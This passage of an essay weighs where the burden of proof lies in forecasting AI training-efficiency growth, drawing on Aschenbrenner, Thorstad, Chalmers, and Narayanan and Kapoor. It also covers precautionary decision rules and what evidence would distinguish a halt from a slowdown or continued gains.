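Ruling out a halt would change the random-walk estimate only slightly. Removing its 6% chance of no gain and scaling up the rest raises the chance of at least a tenfold gain from 80% to 85%, and the chance of at least a hundredfold gain from 50% to 53%. Almost all the uncertainty in the forecast is about the rate of progress, so it would remain.

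A slowdown could also matter nearly as much as a halt. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Over four years, the three possible futures give:

| Efficiency after today | Growth in effective compute over four years |
|---|---|
| Continues to triple every year | 20,700 times |
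| Slows to 1.4 times a year | 980 times |
| Halts | 256 times |

With the slowdown, effective compute is 4 times as high as with a halt but one twenty-first as high as with continued tripling. For someone predicting how capable the best models will be, wrongly ruling out the slowdown would be the bigger mistake.

Anyone who asserts a specific rate, whether 0.5 OOM a year or 0.1, also bears a burden of proof. A forecaster with little evidence should spread the probability over a wide range. Aschenbrenner did give a wide range, and he put "maybe" before his best guess. He also began the footnote with "At the very least", which suggests that he meant the burden of proof as a minimum argument, not his whole case.

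His best defence is that a forecaster has to choose some central rate, and the past average is less arbitrary than a slower rate chosen by instinct. This is a fair reply to a critic who has no alternative. But forecasting competitions have repeatedly found that damped trends, which flatten over time, do better at long range, so a critic can also have a principled reason to choose a slower rate.

### Is continued growth an extraordinary claim?

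In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on people who predict sustained growth. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is low, and thinks such claims need strong evidence before anyone gives them much credence.

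Thorstad thinks that projecting a past growth rate doesn't meet that standard. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing. Thorstad also objects to arguing from a single period in a technology's history, especially an early one, when researchers still have easy discoveries to make. He points out that drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

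Aschenbrenner's efficiency forecast requires four more years of growth on top of twelve, at a rate that isn't accelerating. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. In one of his own examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving on schedule because companies spent so much more on research. Thorstad thinks such spending can't be sustained, which is a good reason to expect an eventual slowdown, but not one by 2027.

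Karnofsky replies to this kind of objection that what looks extraordinary depends on how much history you consider. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, so a sudden jump in growth would break the pattern. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that acceleration leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky uses this projection to argue against setting a very high burden of proof, not as his main forecast. He also quotes another report's conclusion that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

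A similar choice arises with AI efficiency. A gain of 3.2 times a year is ordinary compared with AI's own past, but faster than any of the cost declines in the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. I can't see a good reason to use only one of these comparisons. With a prior based on both, I would expect gains to continue at a somewhat slower rate.

### Chalmers asks for the obstacle

The philosopher David Chalmers wants sceptics to say exactly what will go wrong. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that human-level AI will lead to superintelligence, and that this will happen within centuries "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

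One objection is that the clause "absent defeaters" makes the argument impossible to refute. Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog post about a talk version of the paper, complained that the clause seemed to cover anything that might get in the way, and that Chalmers refused to define his levels of AI. Chalmers answers both complaints in the published paper. He defines the levels and points out that his conclusion would be almost trivial if a defeater were anything that could prevent superintelligence. Diminishing returns, for example, don't count as a defeater, so his argument would be wrong if each improvement made the next one much smaller.

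Chalmers asks something of both sides. Opponents should say which obstacle they expect, and proponents should argue that no such obstacle will stand in the way. His categories carry over to training efficiency quite well:

- Diminishing returns might make each further gain smaller.
- Gains on test text might stop bringing useful abilities with them.
- Developers might run short of chips or text.
- Companies might decide that the search costs too much, or governments might restrict it.

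A sceptic who picks one of these makes a claim that people can investigate. In a later reply, Chalmers reports only partial success in getting his critics to do this. Of seven commentators who rejected the idea outright, three engaged with his premises in detail and four didn't really engage with them.

One of the three, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, objected that improvements can continue forever and still approach a limit if each is smaller than the last by a constant factor. Chalmers replied that he had specified a minimum size for each step, but he conceded that a critic could question whether steps of that size would keep coming. Aschenbrenner's argument is open to the same question. On a damped trend whose growth rate falls by a quarter each year, for instance, gains never stop, but their total never exceeds a hundredfold. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in the footnote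 and still reject the forecast.

Chalmers's own argument implies nothing about the rate over four years. He allowed for a timescale of centuries, and he thought extrapolating hardware trends was a poor guide because the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms.

### Can a trendline predict its own end?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in June 2024 on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They called Aschenbrenner's arguments thought-provoking but "fundamentally an exercise in trendline extrapolation". They had written most of the post before his essay appeared, and it was more about the growth of models in general than about training efficiency.

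They argue that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, which matters little to users, and that no comparable law predicts which new abilities a larger model will have. They add that when a trend stops suddenly, the line "itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau". Their examples are processor clock speeds and airliner speeds. In both cases, they say, companies decided that more speed was not worth the cost, and outsiders could hardly have predicted when.

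Aschenbrenner had already called it a misconception that scaling applies only to loss and not to abilities. He cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4, where scores on coding problems improved smoothly over six orders of magnitude of compute once the company chose a suitable metric. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a smooth metric would make new abilities predictable, but say such metrics are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

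Their point about plateaus also applies to sceptics. If a trend line shows no sign that it is about to flatten, nobody can use it to predict a plateau, so sceptics need other evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies were already using all the readily available text and had good commercial reasons to build smaller models. OpenAI's pre-training loss then barely changed until early 2026, as they might have expected, but its models became much more capable by other means.

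Many predictions of a halt are vague about timing. In late 2024 Gary Marcus told Time that AI seemed to have hit the wall he had been warning about since 2022, adding "I didn't know exactly when it would happen". A single year of progress can't refute a prediction that has no date. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that limited resources must end every period of exponential growth, but says that the real question is when. Aschenbrenner would agree that efficiency has a ceiling, so the general argument doesn't count against a forecast for 2027.

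Despite their doubts about extrapolation, Narayanan and Kapoor now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. One can therefore deny that a straight trend line proves progress will continue, and still expect it to continue for other reasons.

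### Preparing for something you don't expect

What a forecaster should believe and what a planner should do are different questions. A planner should take a precaution if

probability × loss avoided > cost of the precaution

A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 5%. Blackstone's rule likewise sets the standard of proof by comparing the harm of convicting an innocent person with the harm of acquitting a guilty one.

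Suppose a regulator writes a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency rises a hundredfold, a developer can build an equally capable model with 10²³ FLOP, and the rule no longer covers it. Even if the regulator thinks a hundredfold gain is unlikely, it can require a yearly review of the threshold without proof that the trend will continue, because a review takes little effort.

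The same reasoning supports preparing for a slowdown. In Fortune (2025), Marcus observed that almost the whole generative AI industry, including a data-centre project announced at half a trillion dollars, rests on the presumption that scaling will keep working. An investor who thinks continued progress is likely may still want to know how a loan would be repaid if progress slowed.

Chalmers applies this to research. He thinks even a 1% chance of a rapid rise to superintelligence within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. People with very different forecasts can also agree on what to do. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expect much faster change set out measures they both support, including independent audits, more openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems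 on its own.

This reasoning works best for cheap precautions. If avoiding the $20 million loss cost $15 million, the planner would need a probability above 75%, and the evidence about the trend would matter a great deal. A small chance of rapid progress doesn't justify every measure regardless of price, and a planner may have to compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting.

### What evidence would meet the burden?

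Each forecast needs a different kind of support:

| Forecast for the next four years | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Halt | A named limit, a date when it will matter, and a reason why developers can't get around it |
| Slowdown | Shrinking yearly gains at a fixed amount of compute, or an end to growth in research staff and experiments |
| Continuation at 0.5 OOM a year | New methods that repeatedly need less than a third of the compute that the previous year's best methods did, in large training runs |

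The supply of public text, which Villalobos and colleagues expected to run out by 2032, comes closest to a specific limit with a date. Aschenbrenner cited research finding that training on the same text more than about 16 times brings almost no further benefit. But running out of text would halt progress only if developers had no substitute.

He argued that they would probably find a solution. Today's models skim a maths textbook, he wrote, while a student reads a few pages slowly, thinks about them and discusses them with friends, so there should be ways for models to learn more from each page. This comparison makes a solution plausible but doesn't show that anyone has one. He also relied on the confidence of people inside AI companies, whose research on the problem was secret.

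Measurements at a fixed amount of compute, like the one Davidson proposes, would give the other side better evidence than another trendline. The evidence would be stronger if developers repeated the measurements at several sizes and on practical tasks as well as unseen text.

Even good measurements would take years to show whether progress had slowed or stopped. Suppose yearly gains vary by about 0.4 OOM around their average, roughly the figure for other technologies, and we require a difference of at least twice the statistical error. With one series of yearly figures, distinguishing the old average of 0.5 OOM a year from a complete halt would take (2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5)², or about three years of data. Distinguishing it from half that rate would take (2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.25)², or about ten years.

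A single year without gains would also not be enough to show that progress had stopped. With that much variation, a continuing trend shows no gain in about one year in ten by chance. Starting from Laplace's 1 in 14, one flat year would raise the probability that gains had stopped to about 43%. At the end of 2016, after two flat years in image recognition, an observer would have been even more confident that gains had stopped, but new designs ended the pause in 2017.

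More measurements from different companies would shorten the wait, but only the developers can supply them. Courts sometimes place the burden of proof on the side that holds the relevant facts, because the other side can't obtain them. By that principle, much of this burden falls on the companies. Outsiders can estimate the chance of a halt from 12 years of public data and a few comparisons, but OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors know how much compute each recent model took and how well the previous year's method would have done with the same amount.
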